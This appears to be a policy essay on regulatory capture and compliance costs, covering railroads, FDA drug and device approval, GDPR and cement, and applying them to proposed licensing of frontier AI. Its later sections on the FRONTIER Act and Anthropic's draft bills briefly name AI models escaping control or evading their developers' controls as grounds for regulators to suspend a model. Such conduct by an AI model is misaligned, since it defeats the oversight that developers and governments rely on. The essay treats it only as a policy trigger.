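The most frequently quoted evidence about the railroads' regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, is a letter from 1892. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the commission's abolition. He predicted that the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things" and protect the railroads from harsher laws. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows what one interested lawyer expected, not what the commission did.

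The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that many railroad leaders wanted the federal government to stabilize their industry because they had failed to do so themselves. Railroads had formed cartels called pools to share traffic or revenue, but members kept cheating.

The law of 1887 banned pools, which is an obvious difficulty for Kolko's argument. Edward Purcell replied to Kolko in 1967 that railroad managers disagreed among themselves and that many other businesses had fought for regulation to protect their own interests. Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that after 1906 the commission held rates down while costs rose, leaving the railroads short of money for investment. If Martin was right, the commission in those years favored the railroads' customers, possibly too much.

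The case for capture is stronger in later decades. In 1920 Congress let the commission approve pools and set minimum rates, which can stop a firm from undercutting its rivals. The railroads later lobbied for the trucking regulation that Congress enacted in 1935. But much of this was written into the statutes, so the commission was often doing what Congress had told it to do. Trucking companies that already had permits also benefited, so it is hard to say which industry had captured the commission. Agencies can also change, so a finding about the commission in 1935 would not settle whether it was captured in 1887 or 1910.

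### Drug approval

A company needs the FDA's permission to sell a new drug in the United States, and larger companies tend to get it faster. A government study in 1995 found shorter reviews for companies that submitted more applications. Under Stigler's method this would suggest that large companies had captured the FDA.

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, built a mathematical model to see whether the same pattern could appear without capture. In the model, producers have no political influence. The regulator wants to protect its reputation for safety, and it cannot easily reverse an approval. While it waits, it observes the harm that a drug does in trials:

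X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here X(t) is the harm observed by time t, μ is the drug's true danger, z(t) is random variation and σ is the size of that variation. Waiting longer improves the estimate of μ but frustrates patients who want the drug. The regulator approves the drug when the benefit of approval exceeds the value of learning more.

A simpler example shows why this favours familiar companies. Suppose approving either of two drugs brings a benefit of 10, minus any harm the drug does. Another trial would reveal the harm exactly, but the delay would mean a loss of 1. An unknown company's drug is equally likely to do harm of 2 or 14, an average of 8, so approving it now gives an expected gain of 2. If the regulator waits, it will approve the drug half the time, for a gain of 8, and reject it otherwise. That gives an average gain of 4, or 3 after subtracting the loss from delay, so the regulator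 waits.

A familiar company's drug does harm of either 8 or 9, an average of 8.5. The regulator would approve it in either case, so the trial has no value and immediate approval is best. The familiar company gets to market first with a drug that is, on average, slightly more harmful. This happens because the regulator has less to learn about the company's drug, not because it prefers that company or especially dislikes risk.

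In Carpenter's model, the first company to seek approval for a treatment for a disease also has an advantage, because patients press hard for approval when they have no treatment and press less once they have one. A later drug may therefore wait longer for approval even if it is better. Large companies are often first, and they can also survive a delay that would ruin a small company.

Carpenter's model assumes that producers have no influence, so it cannot show that the FDA is free of capture. He notes that political influence, where it exists, could add to these advantages. The model does show that faster approval for large companies is not enough to prove capture. Better evidence would be records of companies pressing officials for special treatment, or an advantage that remained after accounting for familiarity and order of arrival.

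### Meat inspection

Large meat packers supported federal inspection before Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* caused a scandal about their plants in 1906. Several European countries had restricted American pork in the 1880s over fears of disease, and an official inspection stamp helped reopen those markets. Kolko used the packers' support as evidence that big business had wanted regulation, partly because inspection would also burden smaller competitors.

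A rule can be good for the public even when the companies it regulates support it. Buyers could not see whether meat was diseased, so a trustworthy stamp helped them as well as the packers who sold sound meat. The federal law also did not cover meat that stayed within one state, so it did not apply to the smallest competitors.

The packers came closer to capture when they fought over the details in 1906. Senator Albert Beveridge's bill would have made them pay for inspection and put dates on canned meat. They and their allies in the House of Representatives got both provisions removed, and taxpayers paid for the inspectors. Intent and action are easy to show. It is less certain that removing the fees hurt the public, because inspectors who depended on the packers for money might have been less strict. Removing the dates is harder to defend, since buyers would have known how old the meat was.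 If this was capture, it was weak, because the final law still greatly extended inspection. The packers also failed to get broad rights to challenge inspectors in court, which President Theodore Roosevelt opposed.

### Capture that leaves entry open

An industry can capture a regulator without keeping new competitors out. Suppose a safety test costs an oil company $2 million per well and prevents an average of $5 million in damage to other people. If the companies persuade inspectors to skip the test, they save $2 million per well and the public loses an average of $5 million. New companies save the money too, so entry becomes easier.

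Many people thought the industry had captured the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. Investigators had found some of its staff socialising with industry managers. Christopher Carrigan, whose study Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that the industry did influence the agency, but that voters and elected politicians had also pushed it in the industry's direction. He also found that Congress had given it aims that could conflict, since it both collected the government's revenue from drilling and policed the drillers.

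The intent is clearer in the case of Lincoln Savings and Loan, a California lender. Its owner, Charles Keating, gave or raised about $1.3 million for the campaigns and causes of five US senators. In 1987 the senators met federal regulators who were investigating Lincoln's risky investments. The regulators' San Francisco office recommended seizing the firm, but officials in Washington took the case away from that office, and Lincoln stayed open until 1989. Its collapse cost taxpayers more than $2 billion. Keating said openly that he hoped his money had bought influence, while the senators said they had only been helping a constituent. One firm's success in one dispute is not the repeated pattern that Carpenter and Moss require, but it shows that a favour can be expensive for taxpayers even when it shuts out no competitor.

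## How compliance costs favour large firms

A sensible rule written by an honest regulator can still keep small firms out of a market. This happens mainly because part of the compliance cost, meaning the money and delay involved in meeting a rule, is the same however much a firm sells.

### A fixed cost and the size of a firm

Suppose every firm in an industry must employ a safety team and pay an outside auditor, at an illustrative cost of $20 million a year. A firm with $40 million in revenue would spend half of it on compliance and would probably close, while a firm with $5 billion would spend 0.4%. If sales volumes held steady, the small firm would have to raise its prices by 50% to recover the cost, and the large firm by only 0.4%.

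A cost that grows in proportion to sales has no such effect. If an inspector charges $1 for each unit, a firm that sells 100 times as much pays 100 times as much. Many rules impose both kinds of cost. Under a privacy law, for example, a company may pay once to redesign its database and again each time a customer asks to see their records.

A fixed cost can also change how many firms a market will support. In the earlier numerical example, buyers follow the rule P = 100 − Q and each unit costs 20 to make. Suppose the firms are in Cournot competition and each has a fixed cost of 250 a year. Four firms each earn 256 before that cost and keep 6. A fifth firm would lose money, so nobody else enters. If a new rule adds 100 to each firm's fixed cost, all four lose money until one leaves. The other three then earn 400 each, pay fixed costs of 350 and keep 50. Each is 44 better off despite the added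 cost, because it has one fewer competitor and the price has risen from 36 to 40.

The result depends on how close the firms already were to closing. If the fixed cost had started at 200 and the rule had added 50, all four would have stayed open, the price would still be 36, and each firm's profit would have fallen by 50.

### Delay, uncertainty and exemptions for existing plants

A firm waiting for permission to sell its product still has to pay its staff. A start-up that spends $2 million a month would need another $20 million to survive a ten-month wait, while an established firm can cover its costs with revenue from other products. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young medical device companies. The FDA's usual route for moderate-risk devices cost them $24 million on average and delayed sales by ten months, and the route for high-risk devices cost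 $75 million. The companies reported their own costs and had some reason to overstate them.

Vague rules add legal fees, and a lawyer may charge a firm with a thousand customers about as much as one with ten million to work out what a law requires. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than those that followed. The novelty of the technology explained little of the wait. Approval times fell once the FDA published objective guidelines, which suggests that pioneers had lost time because nobody had settled what evidence the agency needed. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers. In drugs, by contrast, the first company to treat a disease tends to get faster approval, so a regulator's effect on newcomers can differ even between two parts of the same agency.

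Penalties can also be larger for small firms relative to their revenue. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. That maximum is twice the annual revenue of a company with €10 million in revenue, but 4% for any company with more than €500 million. Regulators need not impose the maximum, but a small company's investors have to allow for the possibility.

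Legislators often exempt existing plants from new standards because they were built under the old rules and are expensive to refit. Newcomers then face a cost that established competitors avoid. Under American rules of 1977, firms needed a costly permit to build a new plant or substantially modify an old one. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, thinks these rules probably made it harder to enter the cement industry. The rules also gave owners a reason to keep old equipment running, so such exemptions can work against a rule's purpose.

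### Raising rivals' costs

A firm may welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive others out and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs is safer because the firm can profit at once, even if its rivals stay in business. A compulsory product standard may shut rivals out of the market while costing the firm almost nothing, as when Charles I made London's soap-boilers give up the whale oil they normally used.

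Firms can also raise their rivals' costs without government. Salop and Scheffman mention boycotts, advertising races and wage agreements. In an American coal case that the economist Oliver Williamson analysed in 1968, an industry-wide wage contract hurt small mines most, because they used more labour per ton than the mechanised mines of the large companies.

A model with one large firm and many small ones that accept its price can show when a firm gains. Buyers again follow P = 100 − Q, and the large firm's units cost 20 each. The small firms' first unit costs 20 and each further unit costs 1 more than the last, so at a price of 40 they supply 20 units. The large firm earns its highest profit, 800, by setting that price and selling 40 units.

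A new rule adds 10 to the cost of each unit that the small firms make, so they supply less at any given price. If the large firm kept selling 40 units, the price would rise by 5. Whether the large firm gains depends on how much the rule adds to its own costs.

| Extra cost per unit for the large firm | Price | Large firm's profit | Small firms' sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40 | 800 | 20 |
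| 0 | 42.5 | 1,012.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 43.5 | 924.5 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 45 | 800 | 15 |
| 10 | 47.5 | 612.5 | 17.5 |

If a rule costs its rivals 10 a unit, the large firm gains if the rule costs it less than 5. The large firm is worse off if it also pays 10, and buyers are worse off in every case.

The general condition for a gain is

ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εs)]

where ΔAC is the rise in the large firm's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in its rivals' cost of making one more unit, and σ is the large firm's market share. The symbols ε and εs measure how strongly buyers and rivals respond to price. In the example the square bracket equals 2. It is smaller when buyers cannot easily do without the product, so the large firm can then bear more of the cost and still gain. It grows very large as the firm's share approaches the whole market. A firm with almost no rivals has little to gain from hurting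 them, unless the rule also stops new ones from appearing.

The formula covers costs that rise with output. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the early theory concentrated on these. A purely fixed cost does not change a rival's cost of making another unit, so it raises the price only if some firms leave the market or stay out of it, as in the four-firm example.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

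In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle went to work for a White House council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators economics, but many of them already knew it. Some companies feared he would remove rules that cost them money.

Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained this with the laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the bars were their competitors. Politicians could use the Baptists' reasons to defend laws that also raised the bootleggers' profits.

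A coalition of bootleggers and Baptists does not show that a rule is bad, though people often use the phrase to discredit one. Suppose a law closes bars on Sundays, and drinkers buy half as much alcohol from bootleggers as they used to drink there. Sunday drinking has halved, and the bootleggers are richer. Whether that is worth the lost jobs and pleasure depends on how much harm the drinking did, which the bootleggers' profits don't measure. In *Bootleggers & Baptists*, Dudley (2018) draws on her years in government to argue that such coalitions are universal. If they are, finding one does not help distinguish a good rule from a bad one.

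The bootleggers evidently expect many people to evade the law, so their support is a reason to check how well it works. Such support can also be a reason to examine a rule's details. One of Yandle's examples is a rule that made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, when a limit for the whole plant would have cut pollution as much for far less money. People who wanted clean air had no reason to prefer the expensive version. Private interests are most likely to have shaped provisions that add cost without adding to the public benefit, although Yandle noted that officials also like simple, uniform rules because they are easier to enforce.

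### Compliance spending by size of firm

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) found that the smallest firms do not spend the largest share of their wage bills on compliance, although they would if fixed costs were the only factor. The estimates combine ratings of how closely 19,636 work tasks relate to regulation with official data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. On average, firms spent 1.34% of their wage bills on following government rules under the narrowest definition, and 3.33% when tax compliance and other broader tasks were included.

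The share rises with firm size up to about 500 employees and then falls. Firms with around 500 employees spend a share 47% greater than the smallest firms do and 18% greater than the largest do, so the largest spend a share about 25% greater than the smallest.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to the many American rules that exempt firms below a certain size. They attribute the later fall partly to large firms' ability to concentrate compliance work in a few specialists. They found no evidence that differences in enforcement mattered much.

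So small American firms are not, on average, the most heavily burdened. But the data cover only existing firms, which leaves out founders who read the rules and gave up. The study also did not separately measure the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up systems. An average across every industry can also hide a rule that has no exemption and falls hardest on the smallest firms.

### Starting a business in 85 countries

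In *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), Djankov, La Porta and colleagues examined the process of starting a firm, which a study of existing firms misses. They recorded every official step needed in 1999 to open the same kind of ordinary small company in the largest city of each of 85 countries, and had local lawyers check the results. The number of procedures ranged from 2 in Canada to 21 in the Dominican Republic. The average was about 10 procedures and 47 business days, with fees equal to 47% of annual income per person.

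The same fee is a heavier burden for a small applicant than for a large one. An entrepreneur in Mozambique paid $256, which is negligible for a multinational company but a large sum in a poor country. Applicants who could pay more could also finish sooner. In Georgia the official process took 69 business days and cost $375, while an advisory firm would complete it in three days for $610.

Countries with more entry procedures had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but not better products, less pollution or more competition. More democratic governments had lighter rules, even after allowing for income. Djankov and colleagues concluded that the rules mostly served the officials who administered them, as in McChesney's account of politicians who profit from threats. Governments took notice, and *The Regulation of Entry*, a later survey by Djankov (2012), counts 193 reforms of entry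 rules in 116 countries between 2003 and 2008.

The comparison cannot prove that heavy entry rules cause corruption, because corrupt governments may write more rules, or a third factor may cause both. It also left out industry-specific requirements, including environmental ones. It is good evidence against making every shopkeeper get many official approvals, but it provides little evidence about requiring tests for a dangerous product.

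### The EU's data protection law

Two studies examined the GDPR's effects in markets with thousands of firms. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, using a computer that appeared to the sites to be in France, and recorded which suppliers' systems each site contacted.

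One week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. A website that passed visitors' data to a careless supplier could itself be breaking the law, so it had reason to choose a well-known one. Fixed costs were probably not the main reason for the shift.

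By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall, but in advertising, the area that regulators watched most closely, websites still used 6% fewer suppliers than before, and concentration was still 6.3% higher. The recovery is hard to interpret because regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have concluded that they could ignore the law. The use of such suppliers had also been growing for years, and there was no comparable group of websites outside the law's reach to show what would have happened without it. Websites' use of companies that sold privacy tools more than doubled.

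Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found larger effects on mobile apps. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

Many of the apps that left had few users. The apps that were never launched may have mattered more, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. When the cost of making apps rises, developers abandon those whose expected revenue no longer covers it, including some that would have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell by nearly the same proportion as the number of all new apps. Using a model of demand and entry, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the loss of new apps would eventually reduce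 consumer surplus by 32%.

They also surveyed 650 German developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided against launching one. These answers support the view that the law caused much of the change. The exact figures are less certain because the GDPR covered any app with European users, which again left no good comparison group, and because anything else that changed in Google's store at the same time could have affected the result. The estimate of lost surplus also excludes the value of better privacy.

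### Drugs and medical devices

In *Regulation and Firm Size*, Thomas (1990) used British drug companies to estimate how American ones would have fared without FDA regulation. He found that FDA rules caused "devastating reductions" in the research productivity of smaller American firms. The largest firms' productivity fell only moderately, and they apparently gained overall because weaker competition increased their sales. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this pattern, although it could arise without anyone intending it. The findings depend on British trends being a fair guide to American ones.

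The FDA's faster approvals for large firms may partly explain why compliance costs favour them. Carpenter's mathematical model showed that this speed advantage could arise without any political influence. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tested this on 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. The agency's familiarity with a company and the advantage of being early to treat a disease together explained up to 70% of the difference in approval times. Familiarity alone explained 30% to 55%. Measures of political strength, such as lobbying budgets, had no consistent effect. A longer wait harms a small firm just as much when political influence isn't the cause, but in that case punishing lobbyists would not help the firm.

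The most recent evidence comes from Rogers, who compared types of medical device that the FDA had moved to a less strict category with similar types that it had not. When devices moved from the high-risk to the moderate-risk category, as soft contact lenses did, the number of new firms entering rose by 600%, and patent applications and submissions to the FDA rose by 140% to 315%. When devices moved from moderate to low risk, the number of new firms entering rose by 72% and the price of procedures using the devices fell by 32%. The largest increases in innovation came from small firms with little experience of the FDA.

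Serious injuries and malfunctions did not rise significantly after the first kind of change, and they fell after the second. Rogers suggests that manufacturers became more careful because low-risk devices lack a legal defence against injury claims that FDA clearance had provided. But these were established products whose dangers doctors already understood. Rogers says that relaxing the rules while people are still discovering how a device can fail may increase the risk.

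### Rules that help newcomers

Some safety rules make it easier to enter a market. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a safe product and nothing for an unsafe one, but cannot tell which is which. If half of unknown sellers' products are safe, a buyer will pay an unknown seller at most 50. A safe product costs 60 to make, so an honest newcomer cannot sell at a profit, while a famous firm can charge 100. Now suppose a rule requires every product to pass an official test, which costs 10 a unit and which only safe products pass. The newcomer can now sell at 70 or more, so the rule hurts the famous firm by exposing it to competition. A voluntary test would help the newcomer just as much, but would not keep unsafe products off the market.

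*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) studies medical devices, a market where a few firms compete and European rules have been less strict than American ones. Its results are consistent with doctors learning something valuable from the tougher American tests, which also delay entry and raise its cost. The GDPR did less to build trust, because in 2018 there was no EU-wide seal to show a website that a small supplier complied. A cautious website therefore had reason to choose a big one.

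Exemptions can spare small firms compliance costs altogether. When Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture in August 2026, Amodei replied that many of the rules his company had supported exempted developers below a certain revenue or level of training spending (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). Amodei has an interest in saying so, but the American data on compliance spending do suggest that exemptions protect small firms. They also give a firm just below the limit a reason not to grow.

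Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety and employment rules, though he concedes chains probably find the rules easier to follow. Restaurants are an easy case, however, because a small one can be as efficient as a large one and an inspection costs little compared with its revenue. Carmaking, his other example, is closer to frontier AI, with high fixed costs and strict safety rules. A few large companies dominate it, but the cost of factories and design would favour large companies even without the rules. Tesla still entered the American market under the same safety standards as its older competitors.

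### Industries with a few very large firms

Most of this evidence comes from industries with hundreds or thousands of firms, so it applies only loosely to frontier AI. Ryan's study of American cement is a closer match. Cement is so heavy that most of it stays within 200 miles of the plant, so each region has only a few producers. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required existing plants to apply for operating permits and new plants to go through a further environmental certification. By industry estimates, the certification added $5 million to $10 million to the cost of a new plant.

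Ryan estimated cement firms' costs before and after 1990 from two decades of data on when they opened, expanded and closed plants. The cost of entry had risen markedly, while the cost of making cement had hardly changed. He then simulated the market under each set of costs. The amendments reduced the combined surplus of buyers and producers by between $810 million and $3.2 billion, not counting any benefit from cleaner air. Existing firms gained because they faced less competition, although simply adding up their compliance bills would have counted them as losers. The result depends on his model of how firms decide to build, but it shows that an ordinary estimate of compliance costs can miss the main effect in a concentrated industry.

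Cement plants last for decades and make a standard product, whereas an AI model may be out of date within a year. The cost of entry is also on a different scale. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.04% of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to computing in 2026, and 2% of the budget of a challenger planning to spend $1 billion a year. The actual cost of AI rules is not yet known, but $20 million a year would seldom decide whether a company tried to reach the frontier. It would ruin a firm with $40 million in revenue if the rules applied to it too.

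Delays could matter more than the expense of compliance. Sacks predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Smaller developers would gain time to catch up if only the most capable models had to wait, but the leaders would benefit if the authority dealt faster with companies it knew, as the FDA does. The studies cannot show which is more likely because they measure average effects across many firms. Only about five developers are at the frontier, and a rule might drive out one of them or none.

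## What licensing can mean for frontier AI

Sacks's prediction of long queues assumes that an official would have to approve each model before release. Most of the laws and bills that critics call licensing would not work that way. They differ in who decides, what standard applies and, most importantly, what happens if the regulator does nothing.

### From disclosure to a licence to develop

| Regime | Who decides whether a model goes ahead | On what standard | If the regulator is silent |
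|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer | Its own published policy | The model goes ahead |
| Registration | The developer, after filing | A complete form and a paid fee | The model goes ahead |
| Compulsory audit | The developer, after an auditor reports | The developer's own policy or a public standard | The model goes ahead, if an auditor is available |
| Power to stop a model | An official or a court | Evidence of danger | The model goes ahead |
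| Approval before release | An official | Evidence of safety | The developer may not release the model |
| Licence to develop | An official | The fitness of the company and its plans | The developer may not train the model |

The same idea of safety can justify giving officials the power to stop a model or requiring developers to get approval before releasing it, but an approval requirement shifts the burden from officials to developers. To stop a model, officials have to open a case, find evidence and defend their decision. Where the law requires approval, they can keep a model off the market by not reviewing the application, and such delays hurt start-ups most.

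Deadlines can blur this distinction. An American company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA objects. But it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it, however long that takes. An AI law could use either arrangement, and people would probably call both "approval".

The table ranks the powers that officials hold, and this ranking may not match how much those powers restrict entry in practice. For example, an agency that approved every application within a week would hold developers back less than one that issued emergency orders every month.

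### State and European law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report on each new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same thresholds and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and Amodei groups it with the other two as "transparency legislation" that Anthropic supported.

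Disclosure laws depend heavily on the developer's good faith. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy. He takes this as a sign that a company may write one document for the law and follow another.

The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so this part of the Act is not a licensing scheme.

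### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July as H.R. 9925, with original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A developer's duties depend on its size over the previous 36 months.

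| Tier | Size over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and register |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor for continuous review |

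The spending test protects small entrants. A start-up that trained a single frontier model for $300 million would stay in the lowest tier no matter how much it earned. A well-funded challenger could reach the middle tier fairly soon, since the threshold of $1 billion over three years averages about $333 million a year.

Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which could become a problem. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. The rules for frontier models would not cover such models, even if they were among the most capable in the world, and only Congress could extend the rules to them.

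Under the registration rule, a large developer must file a statement of its owners and contacts and pay a fee before it develops, releases or operates a frontier model, and it would owe $10,000 for each day it did so unregistered. The rule resembles a licence but is weaker, because the bill does not let officials reject a complete statement or strike a developer off the list. A growing company also has at least 90 days to register after it first reaches the large tier, so it can train a model before it files anything.

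The bill creates real licences, but for assessors rather than developers. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that judges whether a very large developer's safety measures are good enough. In the tier below, the yearly audit checks only whether the company has followed its own framework, which is easier to judge. To license an IVO, a new under secretary of commerce must find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan for assessing developers is adequate. Because "adequate" is so vague, the licence is close to discretionary.

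An IVO must report at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether the response is adequate. The IVO cannot forbid a release, but if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

Under the IVO's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. At a 1% chance of disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. At 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion, so it fails. One competent assessor could easily estimate 1% and another 10%, because there is no record of such disasters to estimate from.

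If the under secretary never licensed an IVO, no developer would have to hire one, because the duty begins a year after the first IVO with room for a client is licensed. But if there were a shortage of IVOs later, a very large developer without one would face penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the attorney general could ask a court to order it to comply.

The bill's strongest power would let the secretary issue emergency orders to frontier developers of any size. The secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident would have to involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without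 meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The time limits work as follows:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The secretary must first let the developer respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to justify the order, but also chooses who conducts the hearing.
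- A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary may renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

Even an order lapses unless the secretary acts again, so inaction still favours the developer. Without a renewal, the longest interruption is 135 days. The developer cannot go to court until the final order, except on constitutional claims, so it might lose up to 45 days before a judge could hear its case. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

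These orders would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might limit the federal government's current, unpublished review of new models.

States could no longer impose their own rules on developers about catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

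House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was still unclear as of 1 December what Democrats would do about AI. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

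### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic has put forward three versions of its own rules since June 2026, and they differ on when the government could stop a model.

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the June framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would publish a risk report every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. To keep developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the framework proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators. Penalties would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations (Quartz, 2026).

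Anthropic's framework is stricter than the FRONTIER Act for some companies and more lenient for others. Suppose one company earns $600 million a year from AI and trains its models with 3 × 10^25 operations. It would be covered by Anthropic's framework but not by the FRONTIER Act. A second company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, has earned $60 million in three years and spends $400 million a year. It would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but would fall outside Anthropic's framework. The second company looks more like a start-up trying to catch the leaders, so on this point Anthropic's proposal is easier on challengers.

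Under the system Amodei described, the government could block models only for unacceptable risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He compared this system to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft. The comparison suggests a stricter system than the one he described, because a manufacturer cannot sell a new type of airliner until the agency certifies the design.

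In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Mother Jones reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could intervene, and the bill could have stopped states from passing stronger laws.

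Mother Jones objected that the government could not act against a model that might kill only a few people, or one that made fraud easier. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 also use the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, so the first objection does not apply only to Anthropic.

The word "imminent" causes a more serious problem. Suppose testers find that a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of anyone planning to make one. Officials could reasonably call that an unacceptable risk. The developer could reply that no attack is imminent, but the model might have been on sale for months by the time one was. The FRONTIER Act also uses the word, but it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so officials could argue under that Act that the risk is present as soon as the model can give such help.

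An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the leaked draft bill represented the June framework. The draft was narrower in at least one important respect, because it added imminence to the test of unacceptable risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the government would have had to prove its case to a court, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws, which it said was not precise enough.

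Amodei's essay of 30 November returned to the broader test and extended it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives a full account of the five principles that he wants Congress to adopt for companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess a model's risks when they began to train it and when they began to use it internally, as well as before release.
- A government agency or an authorised third party would test and audit models, and officials could stop the release, training or internal use of one that posed unacceptable risks.
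- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Safety and security standards would rise with a model's capability, and officials could stop the training or release of a model that fell short.

Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits. thezvi agrees with both points but doubts the audits would have much effect, since the leading companies already test their models and the principles do not specify what would make a test hard to pass.

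None of the five principles requires permission to train a model, but a power to stop training could work like a licence in practice. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would want to know whether officials might stop it partway. The company might not start without an informal assurance, and officials could give one more readily to companies they knew.

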